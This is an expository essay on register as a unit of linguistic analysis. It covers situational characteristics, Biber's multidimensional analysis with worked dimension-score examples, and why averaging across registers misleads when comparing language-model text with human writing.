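# Register as a unit of analysis: why language models cannot be judged without attention to communicative situation

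## What is a register?

A register is a variety of language that people use in a particular kind of situation, such as conversation, news reporting or the research article. Grammar and vocabulary differ so much between registers that a description of "English in general" can be wrong for each of them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce text for all these situations, and people often describe that text in general terms as formal, wordy or almost human. Such descriptions mean little unless we know what situation the text is for.

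In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) claim that an analysis of machine language that ignores register "will always disregard more specific information". Read literally, this is close to a truism, since every summary leaves something out. The claim becomes interesting if the missing information would change a conclusion, for example if a model resembles human writers in news reports but not in conversation, or if accounting for register reverses the ranking of two models. Only measurement can settle whether this happens, and it requires first defining what counts as a situation.

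### Situation, features and function

Nieth and colleagues take their notion of register from *Register, Genre, and Style* (second edition, 2019), a textbook by Biber and Conrad, two linguists who work from large collections of texts. It defines a register as "a variety associated with a particular situation of use". The analyst describes the situation, finds which words and structures are common in texts from it, and then explains why people in that situation would need those forms. Biber and Conrad treat the situation as more basic than the language. To show why, they imagine the reverse, in which a person at a computer wants to produce a text full of pronouns and questions, realises that such a text belongs in a conversation, and goes to find someone to talk to.

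Their checklist for describing a situation has seven headings. Gracheva (2023) reproduces it in full in *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*. Under participants, the analyst notes who produces the language (one person, a group, an institution, or nobody identifiable), who receives it, whether anyone is looking on, and the age, education and profession of the speaker or writer. Under relations among participants, the analyst notes whether they can answer each other, whether one has power over the other, whether they are friends, colleagues or strangers, and how much knowledge they already share.

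Mode, listed in the checklist as "channel", covers whether language is spoken, written or signed, and whether the medium is lasting, like print or a recording, or fleeting, like a remark across a table. Production circumstances concern time. People in conversation compose as they go, whereas writers can plan, revise and edit. Biber and Conrad include listening and reading under the same heading, where the difference is that listeners have to keep up and readers can skim or go back.

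Setting records whether the participants share a time and a place, and whether the place is private or public. Purpose runs from the general (to narrate, explain, persuade, instruct, entertain) to the specific, such as describing a method or summarising several sources, and it includes whether the text offers fact, opinion, speculation or invention. Topic has a broad level, such as sport or religion, and a narrow one. Three familiar registers come out very differently on this checklist:

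| Characteristic | Research article | News report | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | One or more named authors; an uncounted readership of specialists | A reporter, with editors behind; a large general public | Two or more people who take turns as speaker and listener |
| Relations | No direct exchange; much shared specialist knowledge | No direct exchange; little shared knowledge beyond current affairs | Constant exchange; often friends or family with a shared past |
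| Mode | Writing, permanent | Writing, permanent | Speech, gone once spoken |
| Production circumstances | Months to plan, revise and edit; readers can study it closely | Time to edit, but against a deadline; many readers skim | Real time for speaker and listener alike |
| Setting | No shared place or time | No shared place; readers usually see it within a day or so | Shared time and, face to face, shared place |
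| Purpose | To present new findings and persuade other specialists | To inform the public of recent events | Many at once: to swap news, make plans, keep up a friendship |
| Topic | A narrow academic question | Public events | Daily life, with abrupt changes of subject |

Conversation differs from the other registers in almost every row. The research article and the news report are both written, involve no direct exchange with readers, and can be edited. They differ mostly in how much the writer can take for granted and in what readers want from the text.

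### From situation to grammar

Suppose inspectors close a bridge because of a crack. One neighbour might say to another, "They've shut it again, did you see?" The local paper might print, "Engineers closed the Mill Lane bridge on Tuesday after an inspection revealed a crack in a support beam." A journal article two years later might begin, "Early detection of fatigue cracking in steel girders reduces closure times." The subject is nearly the same in all three, but the grammar differs, and the checklist helps explain why.

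Much of this comes from the circumstances in which the language is produced. The neighbour has no time to plan and so tends to use short clauses, adding each one as the thought arrives: "I got there, and it was shut, so I thought, fine, I'll walk." A writer with an afternoon to revise can put the same events into a single clause: "The closure of the bridge forced pedestrians to take a longer route." The noun "closure" replaces the whole clause "it was shut". Such nouns make a text dense, and readers can manage this by slowing down, but listeners cannot.

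Setting explains the use of pointing words. Two people on the riverbank can say "look at this" or "it's worse over here" because both of them see what "this" and "here" refer to. The reporter's readers are somewhere else, so they need "a crack in a support beam". Biber and Conrad transcribe a conversation among friends on their way to a restaurant, in which one says "Here, do you want one?" and another says "Those are good." Someone reading the transcript can't tell from either sentence what is being offered, so a note explains that it is candy.

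Speakers in conversation address each other directly, so they often use "I", "you" and questions. News reports contain few of these forms because their authors address nobody in particular and normally have no reason to mention their own feelings. The relationship between speakers affects how much they spell out. A sister can ask "Did she get it?", but a stranger would need to ask "Did your daughter get the job at the hospital?" It also affects how people make requests. Someone might write "Would you have time to look at my draft?" to a professor and "Read this for me?" to a friend. Purpose affects the form of the verb. Writers use the past tense to report what happened ("engineers closed"), the present to state a general finding ("detection reduces") and the imperative to give instructions ("close the valve").

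Mode is harder to isolate, because people usually speak in real time but have time to revise what they write. Text messages and scripted speeches are exceptions. People often write text messages quickly, to a friend who will answer within a minute, while a speechwriter can revise a script. Topic mainly affects vocabulary, as in words like "girder" and "fatigue".

Each of these forms occurs in more than one register, but how often it occurs varies. Conversation has nouns, for example, and news reports have pronouns. Biber and Conrad stress that very few registers have words or structures of their own, which is why the study of register relies on counts over many texts.

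This account may make usage look more rational than it is. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, complains that linguists have tended to use "register" uncritically, as if situations were naturally linked to certain forms, when appropriateness is a convention that people can and do contest. The objection has some force, since neither time pressure nor shared knowledge explains why a letter to a stranger begins with "Dear". Biber and Conrad do make room for pure convention, but they treat it under "genre" and keep "register" for forms that have a use in the situation.

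### Genre, dialect, style, topic and domain

For Biber and Conrad, genre concerns the conventional structure of a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes or the order of sections in a research article. A genre feature may occur only once, often at the beginning or the end. Register features, such as pronouns, nouns and types of clause, occur throughout a text, so a page from the middle will still show the register but will lack the greeting, abstract or signature.

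Other linguists distinguish register from genre differently. Lee regards them as two views of the same object, with "register" referring to the language and "genre" to the category of texts. The law, for example, has a legal register and genres such as wills and affidavits. In this usage, "conversation" can name either a register or a genre. Lee notes that Biber used "genre" in 1988 for what he was calling "register" by 1995. Machine-learning papers often use "genre" or "domain" for the same thing.

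The terminology is mostly harmless, but one loose usage causes trouble. According to *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019), many researchers who build language software use "register" for any group of texts with some linguistic characteristics in common. Under that definition, a model's news report that reads nothing like journalism falls outside the register, so nobody can count it as a failure. If the register is defined by its situation instead, the text is still a news report because someone asked for one, and its language can be compared with that of human reporters. Lee cites corpus builders who make the related point that nobody could learn how language relates to its context from a collection of texts chosen purely for their linguistic form.

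A person from Glasgow may use a Glasgow dialect all day but change register between breakfast talk, a work email and a formal presentation, because dialect depends on the speaker and register on the occasion. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, add period as a third source of variation, and their example "Scottish novels from the twentieth century written by women" specifies all three. Gracheva compared the effects of register and speaker characteristics in texts by 112 students at Aston University in Britain, who each supplied up to seven kinds, from text messages and interviews to essays and business memos. Register explained a major part of the variation in grammar, while age, gender and individual habit did not help to explain it. The result for age is weak evidence, since nearly all the students were between 19 and 23.

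Style is difficult to separate from register because the same counts of linguistic features can be used to describe both. The difference lies in how the counts are explained. If two novelists write for the same public under the same conditions, one in short sentences and the other in long ones, the situation cannot account for the contrast. Biber and Conrad would attribute it to aesthetic preference, which is what they mean by style. Although "register" often means only a level of formality in everyday use, the checklist has no heading for formality, which tends to follow from relations, setting and purpose together.

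Topic is only one of the seven characteristics of a situation, so it does not identify a register by itself. A journal article on diabetes, a leaflet for patients and a consultation with a doctor can share that topic but belong to three different registers. In the checklist, "domain" means the broad level of topic, such as business or religion. Machine-learning papers use the word more loosely. A "medical domain" dataset might contain all three kinds of text, and an average over it would then describe a mixture of registers.

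### Email, podcasts and dialogue in novels

"Email" names a medium rather than a register, as becomes clear when Gracheva fills in the checklist for the student texts. The interviews get an entry for nearly every characteristic, including the topic, which was always food and eating habits. For emails, Gracheva can enter a single addressee, a private setting, writing, an electronic medium and time to revise. The entries for relationship, relative power and shared knowledge hold only for the academic emails, and purpose and topic stay blank. Particular kinds of email do have a definite situation, such as a student's email to a professor about a late essay or an automatic absence notice. John Benjamins (2025) published a journal issue that includes a whole article on out-of-office emails.

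Biber and Conrad allow registers at any level of generality, from academic prose to research articles to medical research articles to the methods sections of experimental medical articles. They recognise no single correct level and leave the choice to the goals of the study. The narrower the category, the more exactly one can describe its situation and its language. Anyone who reports that a model "writes academic prose well" has chosen a level, whether or not they say so, and the finding may not hold for methods sections.

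A podcast transcript is a written record of speech, and its grammar reflects the conditions under which people spoke, so a transcript of unscripted talk should resemble talk. But "podcast" covers a solo host with a script, an interview, and two friends chatting for an audience of thousands who cannot reply. Karlgren (2022), in *Lexical variation in English language podcasts, editorial media, and social media*, compared the vocabulary of podcast transcripts with that of editorial text, social media, film dialogue and telephone calls. Most of the differences were the expected ones between speech and writing, dialogue and monologue, and scripted and unscripted language. Podcasts also differ greatly from one another in these ways, so a researcher who wants to study a register would do better to begin with a narrower category, such as "unscripted two-person podcast".

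Dialogue in novels raises a deeper problem because it has two situations. The author sits alone, with months to revise, and writes for strangers, while the characters talk face to face. Biber and Conrad say that the situation in the fictional world is the one that matters for the language of fiction, which would make dialogue a kind of conversation. Egbert and Mahlberg (2020), in *Fiction*, tested this by separating the words inside quotation marks from those outside in 44 nineteenth-century novels, 15 of them by Dickens. In one passage of *Oliver Twist*, 79 words of speech contain 20 first- and second-person pronouns and contractions, while 77 words of narration contain none.

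A scale derived from counts of many features places conversation near the top and dense expository prose near the bottom. Across all the novels, dialogue averaged 24.5 in Dickens and 20.1 in the other novelists, between interviews at 17.1 and face-to-face conversation at 35.3. Narration averaged −2.0 and −4.0, close to the −0.8 of general fiction. So the imagined situation strongly shapes the dialogue, but the dialogue still differs from real conversation. The author's time to revise may explain the remaining gap, and historical change may also contribute, since the conversations behind the 35.3 figure date from the twentieth century. A single figure for "fiction" depends partly on how much the characters talk, and in these novels the share of words inside quotation marks ranged from 17% to 51%.

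### Field, tenor and mode

The linguist T. B. W. Reid introduced the term "register" in 1956 for varieties of speech and writing that go with different social situations, but the idea behind it is older. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had argued that words get their meaning from what people do with them in a "context of situation". The British linguist J. R. Firth built on this to oppose the then dominant view that linguists should study a language as one abstract system. He held that a language is many systems, each adapted to its contexts.

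Firth's student M. A. K. Halliday turned this into a scheme with three variables. Field is what is going on, including the subject matter. Tenor is the relationship between the participants. Mode is the role language plays in the event, including whether it is spoken or written. For the two neighbours at the bridge, the field is passing on local news, the tenor is that of equals who know each other, and the mode is spontaneous talk.

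The scheme is easy to remember but hard to apply consistently. Gracheva reports that Ruqaiya Hasan, a close collaborator of Halliday, found no "checkable" criteria in it for analysing a situation. To measure anything with it, researchers have to divide its variables into smaller ones. *Towards an understanding of contextual features that influence the linguistic formality*, an article on British Sign Language, uses seven features, dividing mode, for example, into turn-taking and preparedness. Biber and Conrad's checklist is more thorough. It splits tenor into participants and relations, mode into channel and processing circumstances, and most of field into setting, purpose and topic. From the 1980s on, Biber added counting over large collections of text, and Conrad (2022), in *Register in Corpus Linguistics*, credits that work with making register both an object of empirical study and a theoretical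 concept in the discipline.

### Corpora, language models and prompts

Grieve and colleagues define a corpus as a sample of texts from a particular variety of language. A corpus of telephone calls, for example, represents telephone conversation in general, and how well it does so depends on how the calls were collected. A language model is also trained on a corpus. It learns to predict each next word in an enormous number of texts, and afterwards generates text by making such predictions one after another. Grieve and colleagues observe that developers seldom describe these texts more closely than as "a broad swath of internet data". They argue that every language model nevertheless models some variety, the one its training corpus represents, even if nobody has worked out which that is. If they are right, a model has learned a mixture of registers in unknown proportions, and there is no neutral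 "language in general" for it to have learned instead.

A model with only this training is a base model, which simply continues text. Given the heading "Minutes of the meeting on 4 March", it will probably carry on with minutes. If asked to write some minutes, it may well add further requests, as if the first came from a list. Developers therefore train most models a second time to follow instructions and answer users, which produces an instruction-tuned model. OpenAI made the original ChatGPT by adapting a base model of the GPT-3.5 generation for dialogue. Grieve and colleagues remark that this dialogue is less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation, which is unsurprising if a chatbot's reply has its own communicative situation.

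A prompt is the text a person gives a model to work from. A base model continues the prompt, whereas an instruction-tuned model can be given a prompt that describes a situation. Nieth and colleagues wrote prompts that describe situations, and they used only instruction-tuned models because base models tend not to follow instructions. For fiction, they told the model that it was a participant on an online creative writing forum, where members write stories from each other's suggestions. They then asked it for an opening of at least 400 words to a story based on a suggestion that a real member had posted. In the terms of the checklist, this prompt specifies participants, medium, purpose and topic, but not production circumstances, such as whether members write their stories quickly or work on them for a week.

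To judge a model's text, the researcher needs a reference corpus of human texts from the same situation. Nieth and colleagues used stories from a forum for fiction, recorded British conversations for speech, and BBC articles for news. All their human texts date from before the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, because later collections might include text written by a model.

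## How are registers measured, and how sharply do they separate?

To compare a model's news reports with those of human reporters, a researcher has to describe the language of both in numbers. The standard method in register studies is multidimensional analysis, which Biber set out in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). Biber counted dozens of grammatical features in several hundred texts, used statistics to find which ones tend to occur together, and scored every text on each group. The scale on which Dickens's dialogue fell between interviews and face-to-face conversation comes from that study.

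### Counting 67 features

Biber's material was mostly British. According to *Dimensions of English*, an online course unit from the University of Bamberg, it consisted of the LOB corpus (about 500 written texts from 15 genres), 87 spoken texts from the London-Lund Corpus, and a set of personal and professional letters.

A program labels every word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, then applies rules that look for particular words or sequences. R Documentation's *Biber's (1988) register features for the British National Corpus* lists all 67 features in 16 groups. Some rules need only a list of words. "Private verbs", such as "believe", "doubt" and "know", refer to states of mind, while "public verbs", such as "assert" and "mention", refer to acts of speaking. Other rules look for a construction, such as a relative clause that begins with a preposition ("the manner in which he was told").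 Average word length and the type-token ratio are the only two features that are not counts. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, and it shows how varied the vocabulary is.

All other features are converted to rates per 1,000 words. A text of 2,000 words with 30 contractions has a rate of 15, and so does a text of 400 words with six. Without this step, long texts would seem to use every feature more often.

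Programs count some of these features badly. Speakers often drop the word "that", as in "I think he went", so a program must detect a missing word. The R Documentation data cover 4,048 texts but leave out this feature, along with clauses joined by "and", because automatic methods cannot identify either accurately enough. Excluding dropped "that" matters because it is the second strongest marker of conversational language in the 1988 results.

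Two programs may also use the same name for different things. A "sentence relative" is a clause that comments on a whole statement, as in "They shut the bridge, which annoyed everyone." Lancaster University's *Conversation and speech in American English* is a teaching text that rebuilds Biber's method with its own search rules, but its example of the feature is "The present book, which is the first…", where the clause describes only the book. In Lancaster's counts, the feature is more common in academic prose than in conversation, the opposite of what the 1988 results would suggest.

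Vocabulary is easier to count and gives part of the same picture. Lancaster compared the words in 31 American conversations with those in the British National Corpus. "I", "you", "know" and "yeah" were among the ten most over-represented words in the conversations, and "the", "of", "in" and "as" were among the ten most under-represented, which fits talk with many pronouns and few nouns. But word counts reflect topic as well as situation. In Lancaster's sample of public speech, "test" and "NAEP" (a US programme of school assessment) also stood out, but only because two of the transcripts came from meetings about school testing. Counts of pronouns or relative clauses depend much less on topic.

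### Which features go together

A list of 67 separate rates is hard to interpret, partly because the rates do not vary independently. Texts with many uses of "you" also tend to have many contractions and questions, and few nouns. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between features. Each feature has a loading on each factor, usually between −1 and 1, which shows how closely the two are related.

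On Biber's first factor, private verbs have a loading of 0.96, contractions 0.90, present-tense verbs 0.86 and first-person pronouns 0.74. Nouns have a loading of −0.80, and long words, prepositions and varied vocabulary also have negative loadings. The calculation uses no information about who produced the texts or why. The loadings show only that texts with many of the features with positive loadings tend to have few of those with negative loadings.

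The analyst still has to make choices. The demonstration for pybiber, a current software package for this kind of analysis, uses 170 student papers from 17 university disciplines. It drops the two features that have no correlation above 0.2 with any other. The first possible factor captures as much variation as 9.7 single features and the second as much as 4.5, after which the values decline slowly. One common rule is to keep every factor with a value above 1, which here would mean at least ten. Another is to stop where the values level off, and the demonstration keeps three. Biber kept seven, but only one feature, the verbs "seem" and "appear", has its main loading on the seventh. Most researchers work with his first five or six.

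A factor becomes a "dimension" once the analyst has explained why its features go together. Biber called the first dimension "involved versus informational production". It runs from unplanned, interactive talk to edited writing packed with information.

Interpreting the factor is the least mechanical step. The positions of the registers count against the reasonable objection that the factor merely separates speech from writing. On the University of Bamberg's chart of the 1988 results, personal letters average almost 20, higher than interviews, although letters are written and interviews spoken. Prepared speeches score about the same as romance fiction. Biber's label fits both cases because it refers to purpose and production circumstances rather than to mode.

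### Working out a score

To place a text on a dimension, the analyst first standardizes each of its rates. Lancaster University gives the formula, in which F is the text's rate for a feature, μ is the average rate in the whole collection, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely texts differ from that average:

z = (F − μ) / σ

A z of 2 means that the text's rate is two standard deviations above the average, and a z of 0 means that it is exactly average. The dimension score D adds up the z values of the features with positive loadings and subtracts those of the features with negative loadings:

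D = Σ z (positive features) − Σ z (negative features)

The loadings determine which features enter the sum and with which sign, but they are not weights. Private verbs, with a loading of 0.96, count no more than modal verbs of possibility such as "might", with a loading of 0.50. Each feature counts only towards the dimension on which it has its largest loading.

Consider two passages of 50 words each. In the first, someone is talking to a neighbour:

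> They've shut the bridge again, did you see? I got there at eight and there was a fence up, so I walked. It took an hour. And nobody knows when it'll open, they just say soon. You should leave early tomorrow, or get the train with me if it's running.

The second might come from a journal article:

> Detecting fatigue cracks in steel girders early shortens bridge closures. This study compares records from 40 bridges over ten years. Where engineers had installed permanent sensors, they found most new cracks before the annual inspection, and the average closure fell from fifteen days to six.

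The table below uses five of the 28 features of dimension 1. The averages and standard deviations come from Lancaster's collection of 125 American texts. In a passage of 50 words, each occurrence of a feature adds 20 to its rate per 1,000 words.

| Feature (sign) | Average rate (standard deviation) | Neighbour: count, rate, z | Article: count, rate, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 11.04 (15.72) | 3, 60, 3.11 | 0, 0, −0.70 |
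| First-person pronouns (+) | 18.42 (20.26) | 3, 60, 2.05 | 0, 0, −0.91 |
| Second-person pronouns (+) | 8.69 (12.54) | 2, 40, 2.50 | 0, 0, −0.69 |
| Nouns (−) | 209.61 (71.20) | 4, 80, −1.82 | 16, 320, 1.55 |
| Prepositions (−) | 95.02 (31.70) | 2, 40, −1.74 | 8, 160, 2.05 |

The neighbour's score is 3.11 + 2.05 + 2.50 − (−1.82) − (−1.74) = 11.22. Few nouns and prepositions give negative z values, and subtracting them raises the score. The article's score is −0.70 − 0.91 − 0.69 − 1.55 − 2.05 = −5.90. "Detection" and "inspection" do not count as nouns here, because Biber's list puts words ending in "-tion" under nominalizations, which belong to dimension 3.

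Fifty words are far too few for a reliable score. One more "I" from the neighbour would add almost a point. Rare features cause worse problems, even in longer texts. In Lancaster's collection, clauses like the one in "You know what I mean" have an average rate of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so one extra example in a text of 500 words raises the score by 3.3 points, while one extra noun lowers it by 0.03. For this reason, dtagger, a program that scores new texts against the 1988 averages, sensibly ignores features that were rare in Biber's data by default.

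A score also depends on the collection that supplies the averages. Lancaster's conversations average 29.0 on dimension 1, its public speech 14.6 and its academic prose −9.2. In the 1988 study, face-to-face conversation is at about 35 and academic prose at about −15. Lancaster's academic prose is closer to zero at least partly because it makes up 80 of the 125 texts, which pulls the collection's average toward it. Dimension 1 scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable, and a reader should check which averages each study used.

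### Why one dimension is not enough

The table below shows where three registers fall on the first five dimensions, as read from the University of Bamberg's charts of the 1988 results.

| Dimension | Typical features | Face-to-face conversation | News reports | Academic prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational | Private verbs, contractions, "you"; at the other end nouns, long words, prepositions | About 35 | About −15 | About −15 |
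| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns, public verbs | Just below 0 | Just above 0 | Between −3 and −2 |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses, nominalizations; at the other end adverbs, especially of time and place | About −4 | Just below 0 | Between 4 and 5 |
| 4. Overt persuasion | Infinitives, "must", "will", "if" | Between −1 and 0 | Between −1 and 0 | Between −1 and 0 |
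| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | Between −4 and −3 | Between 0 and 1 | Just above 5 |

On dimension 1, news reports and academic prose are practically indistinguishable. Both use many nouns and long words and address readers who cannot reply. Measuring only this dimension would miss the differences between them.

The other dimensions separate news reports from academic prose. Reporters recount events, so they use more past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns than researchers, although far fewer than novelists. Researchers use relative clauses and nominalizations to specify exactly what they mean, while reporters can write "yesterday" and expect readers to know which day. Academic prose also has many more passives and linking words, because its sentences are often about materials or processes and the reasoning that connects them.

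News reports and academic prose differ by only about five points on dimensions 3 and 5, while each differs from conversation by 50 points on dimension 1. But the scales differ in length. Dimension 1 adds up 28 features and dimension 5 only six, and all the registers in the 1988 study lie within about ten points of each other on dimension 5, so a five-point gap there is half the full range.

Conversation, news reports and academic prose have nearly the same score on dimension 4, while professional letters and editorials score highest. Newspaper editorials score above 2 and news reports below 0, so this dimension can separate texts that share a publisher and readership.

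The charts leave out dimension 6, "on-line informational elaboration". Its main features are several kinds of "that" clause, as in "I believe that we can do better", and "this" and "that" before a noun. They are most typical of speeches, where speakers convey information but must put some of it together as they talk. In Lancaster's data, public speech scores 1.23 on this dimension, academic prose 0.84 and conversation −1.19.

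The names of the dimensions can mislead. Lancaster was surprised that conversation scored as more "abstract" than public speech on dimension 5 (−1.76 against −2.77). The result is less odd because the score measures passives and linking words rather than how abstract the ideas are.

### How well register predicts language, and language register

Two registers can have different averages and still overlap heavily. Biber calculated the share of the variation in scores that register accounts for. The share would be 100% if all conversations had one score, all news reports another, and so on. It would be zero if every register had the same average. For the 1988 texts, the figure is 84.3% on dimension 1 and 16.9% on dimension 4.

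The figure for dimension 4 is low because the amount of argument in a text depends on its particular purpose, which most register labels don't specify. The writer of a personal letter, for example, may plead for money or describe a holiday.

The high figure for dimension 1 depends on which registers are in the collection. Biber's collection ranged from telephone calls to official documents, which are more than 50 points apart. In a collection of only news reports and academic prose, the figure would be close to zero. A statement such as "register explains most of the variation in grammar" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the registers and the dimension.

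Narrower categories can still have predictive power. In pybiber's demonstration, all the texts are student papers, labelled only by discipline, yet discipline accounts for 26%, 55% and 29% of the variation on the three dimensions. With 17 groups of ten papers, chance alone would produce about 9%. These dimensions come from the student papers and are not Biber's, so the percentages cannot be compared directly with 84.3% and 16.9%.

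Biber also used dimension scores to predict the register of a text, with a statistical procedure that learns from texts whose registers are known. For news, academic prose and fiction, it classified between 69% and 85% of the test texts correctly, where random guessing would succeed about a third of the time. The scores therefore contain a lot of information about register, but the procedure still misclassified between 15% and 31% of the texts, even though these are three of the most familiar kinds of writing. More similar registers, such as editorials and opinion columns, would presumably be harder to tell apart.

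Some of these errors are probably due to the measure. A reader would recognise most of the misclassified texts at once from their content or layout, which the 67 features ignore. But some texts are hard to place because their category is loosely defined.

### Do registers have boundaries?

If texts from one register often look like texts from another, a sceptic may doubt that registers are real units. Biber and Conrad allow registers at any level of generality, so the lack of a fixed set does not make the theory inconsistent. The harder question is whether, at whatever level the analyst chooses, texts fall into separate groups or shade into one another.

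Some categories are much more uniform than others. Nearly every science-fiction story is an invented narrative for strangers who read for pleasure. Popular magazines print recipes, medical advice, travel pieces and profiles of actors, which differ in purpose and often in how much the reader already knows. The nearest category in the 1988 study, "popular lore", averages about zero on the narrative dimension, while science fiction averages between 5 and 6. Most popular-lore texts might be mildly narrative, or stories and instructions might cancel each other out. We can't tell which from the average alone, and the same problem arises on a larger scale with averages over whole registers.

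Even a category that looks uniform can vary widely. The ten biology papers in pybiber's sample range from −19.7 to 10.8 on the second dimension, although students wrote all of them for the same subject. The two lowest-scoring papers have 36.9 and 40.1 past-tense verbs per 1,000 words, against 24.0 and 26.7 in the present tense. Three of the papers with positive scores have at least 52 present-tense verbs per 1,000 words and at most about 20 in the past tense. The papers probably differ because some report an experiment and others review what is known, which would make "biology paper" at least two registers.

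Biber, Egbert and Keller proposed in 2020 that linguists should treat register as a continuous space of situations. The analyst rates each text on many characteristics, such as how interactive it is or how far it aims to persuade, instead of assigning it to a category. These ratings give the text a position in the space, and two texts can have similar situations even if people call them by different names. Gracheva cites this work as evidence that finer differences in communication explain some of the variation that register labels miss.

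Gracheva's own analysis of texts in seven registers gave similar results. For several registers, including essays, emails and business memos, Gracheva grouped the texts by their distance and direction from the register's average, then compared the situations of typical and untypical texts. The variation within a register followed fine differences in situation, such as the topic of an email or the purpose of an essay. Registers also differed in how much freedom individual writers had.

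A weakness of this kind of argument is that an analyst who already knows that two texts differ in grammar can nearly always find some difference in their situations to explain it. A stricter test would have people rate the situations without seeing the scores, and then check whether the ratings predict the language of new texts. Some variation would remain unexplained even then, because short texts give unstable feature rates. A 30-word text message may seem untypical only because it is so short.

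Whether registers look separate also depends on which ones a researcher collects. In the 1988 study, no register has an average between about 5 and 15 on dimension 1. Interviews, personal letters and conversation lie above this gap, and fiction, professional letters, prepared speeches and all the expository registers lie below it. The gap may not be a natural boundary between involved and informational language, because the study predates text messages, online forums and chatbots, and some of these might well fall in it.

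If the space of situations is continuous, a register is best understood as a region where many texts lie close together and for which people have a name. The name is useful even without exact boundaries, since someone who knows only that a text is a conversation can predict its position on dimension 1 quite well. But two sets of texts with the same label may not be comparable. If a researcher compares a model's "essays" that argue a case with human essays that mostly tell personal stories, the two sets will differ in grammar even if the model writes exactly as people do. The researcher needs to match the situations in detail, including purpose and intended reader, and to report how much the human texts differ among themselves. A model's text that is 5 points from the human average on dimension 1 is unremarkable if human texts are routinely 10 points from that average.

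### A feature list for English in the 1980s

Most current work still uses Biber's list, or something close to it, from *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). That book drew on the LOB corpus, whose texts date from 1961. Biber's own program was never generally available to researchers. *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* explains that others can reconstruct it from an appendix to the 1988 book, as Nini did in 2014, but that this takes time and advanced programming skills.

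As a result, there are several versions, and they differ in detail. The type-token ratio, for example, falls as a text gets longer because writers repeat words, so the calculation has to correct for length. pybiber uses a moving average over stretches of the text, and Lancaster uses a standardized ratio from a different program. The British National Corpus data include punctuation marks in the count. A study that compares human and machine texts should therefore run the same program on both, and should be wary of borrowing human averages from a study that used another.

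*Neurobiber* (2025) extends the list with BIBERPLUS, a toolkit that counts 96 features in Biber's style and can also run the factor analysis. Even with a longer list, a program can count only the features someone has thought to include. The original 67 include no headings, bullet points, links or emoji, so a comparison based on the 1988 list would not detect the headings and bullet points that are conspicuous in many chatbot replies.

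The dimensions also describe how features went together in mid-twentieth-century English, mainly British. Other languages need their own analysis, as researchers have found with Czech. If newspapers now use more contractions than in 1961, a recent news report will score as more "involved" against the 1988 averages than against those of its own time. A researcher can avoid this by running a new factor analysis on new texts, but the new dimensions will differ somewhat from Biber's, which makes comparison with earlier studies harder. pybiber can either score texts against the 1988 averages or run a new analysis. The age of the averages matters less when comparing a model with people, provided that recent human texts from the same register go through the same calculation.

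A more serious problem for machine text is that a dimension score is a sum. If a model's news reports have one standard deviation more nouns and one standard deviation more first-person pronouns than human reports, the differences cancel exactly on dimension 1, and the model appears to match the reporters. Biber could add features up because human writers rarely combine them in this way. A language model may not keep to the same combinations, so a matching dimension score is good evidence of human-like language only if the rates of the individual features match too.

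## Why does an average over registers describe none of them?

An average over registers can hide differences that cancel out, just as a dimension score can. Linguists faced this problem before language models existed. In *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, Biber (2012) criticizes reference grammars and dictionaries of English, most of which describe how a word or construction behaves in English as a whole and take any figures they give from an entire mixed corpus. Biber argues that such average patterns "do not accurately describe any register".

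Biber argues that language varies with situation, so the rate of a feature differs between registers. He then tries to show that these differences are large, at least between conversation and informational writing. If they are, an average over a mixed corpus depends heavily on how much of each register the corpus contains. Adding more conversation changes the average even if people speak and write as before.

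The logic is simple, so the argument depends mostly on the size of the gaps.

### The writer who matches the average

Attributive adjectives are adjectives that stand before a noun, like "large" in "a large number". Biber found 16.5 of them per 1,000 words in conversation and 57.1 in research articles. *Is conversation more grammatically complex than academic writing?* (Biber and Gray, 2011) describes the two collections behind these figures. One has 723 files of American conversation, about 4.2 million words, which volunteers recorded by carrying tape recorders for two weeks. The other has 429 research articles, about 2.9 million words, from science and medicine, education, psychology and history.

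In an equal mix of the two registers, the average is (16.5 + 57.1) / 2 = 36.8 adjectives per 1,000 words. A writer who used adjectives at that rate everywhere would match the average but miss each register by 20.3. The writer's conversations would contain more than twice as many adjectives as real ones, and the articles about a third too few.

Few real texts come close to 36.8 either. Biber reports that register accounts for 84% of the variation in adjective rates. With the two averages 40.6 apart, this implies a standard deviation of about 9 within each register, if both vary equally. The average of the mix is therefore more than two standard deviations from either register's average.

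The equal mix is also arbitrary. Weighting every text in the two collections equally gives an average of 31.6, and weighting every word equally gives about 33. A mix that is nine-tenths conversation gives 20.6, and one that is nine-tenths research articles gives 53.0.

A writer can therefore match the average without matching either register. Any two rates that add up to 73.6 produce the same average, including 57.1 in conversation and 16.5 in articles, the reverse of the actual rates. Suppose another writer uses 22 adjectives per 1,000 words in conversation and 62 in articles. This writer is off by about 5 in each register but averages 42, so a comparison of averages would rank them below the writer who used 36.8 everywhere. Two language models could be misranked in the same way.

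Adjectives are one of several features that Biber counted in these collections. The table below adds the average for an equal mix.

| Feature (rate per 1,000 words) | Conversation | Research articles | Equal mix | Variation that register accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives before a noun ("large number") | 16.5 | 57.1 | 36.8 | 84% |
| Nouns before a noun ("membrane structure") | 19.0 | 57.4 | 38.2 | 52% |
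| Prepositional phrases after a noun ("cracks in the beam") | 6.3 | 51.9 | 29.1 | 94% |
| "That" clauses after a verb ("I thought it was shut") | 10.8 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 66% |
| Adverbial clauses ("because it was shut") | 7.1 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 35% |
| "To" clauses after a verb ("I want to go") | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 13% |

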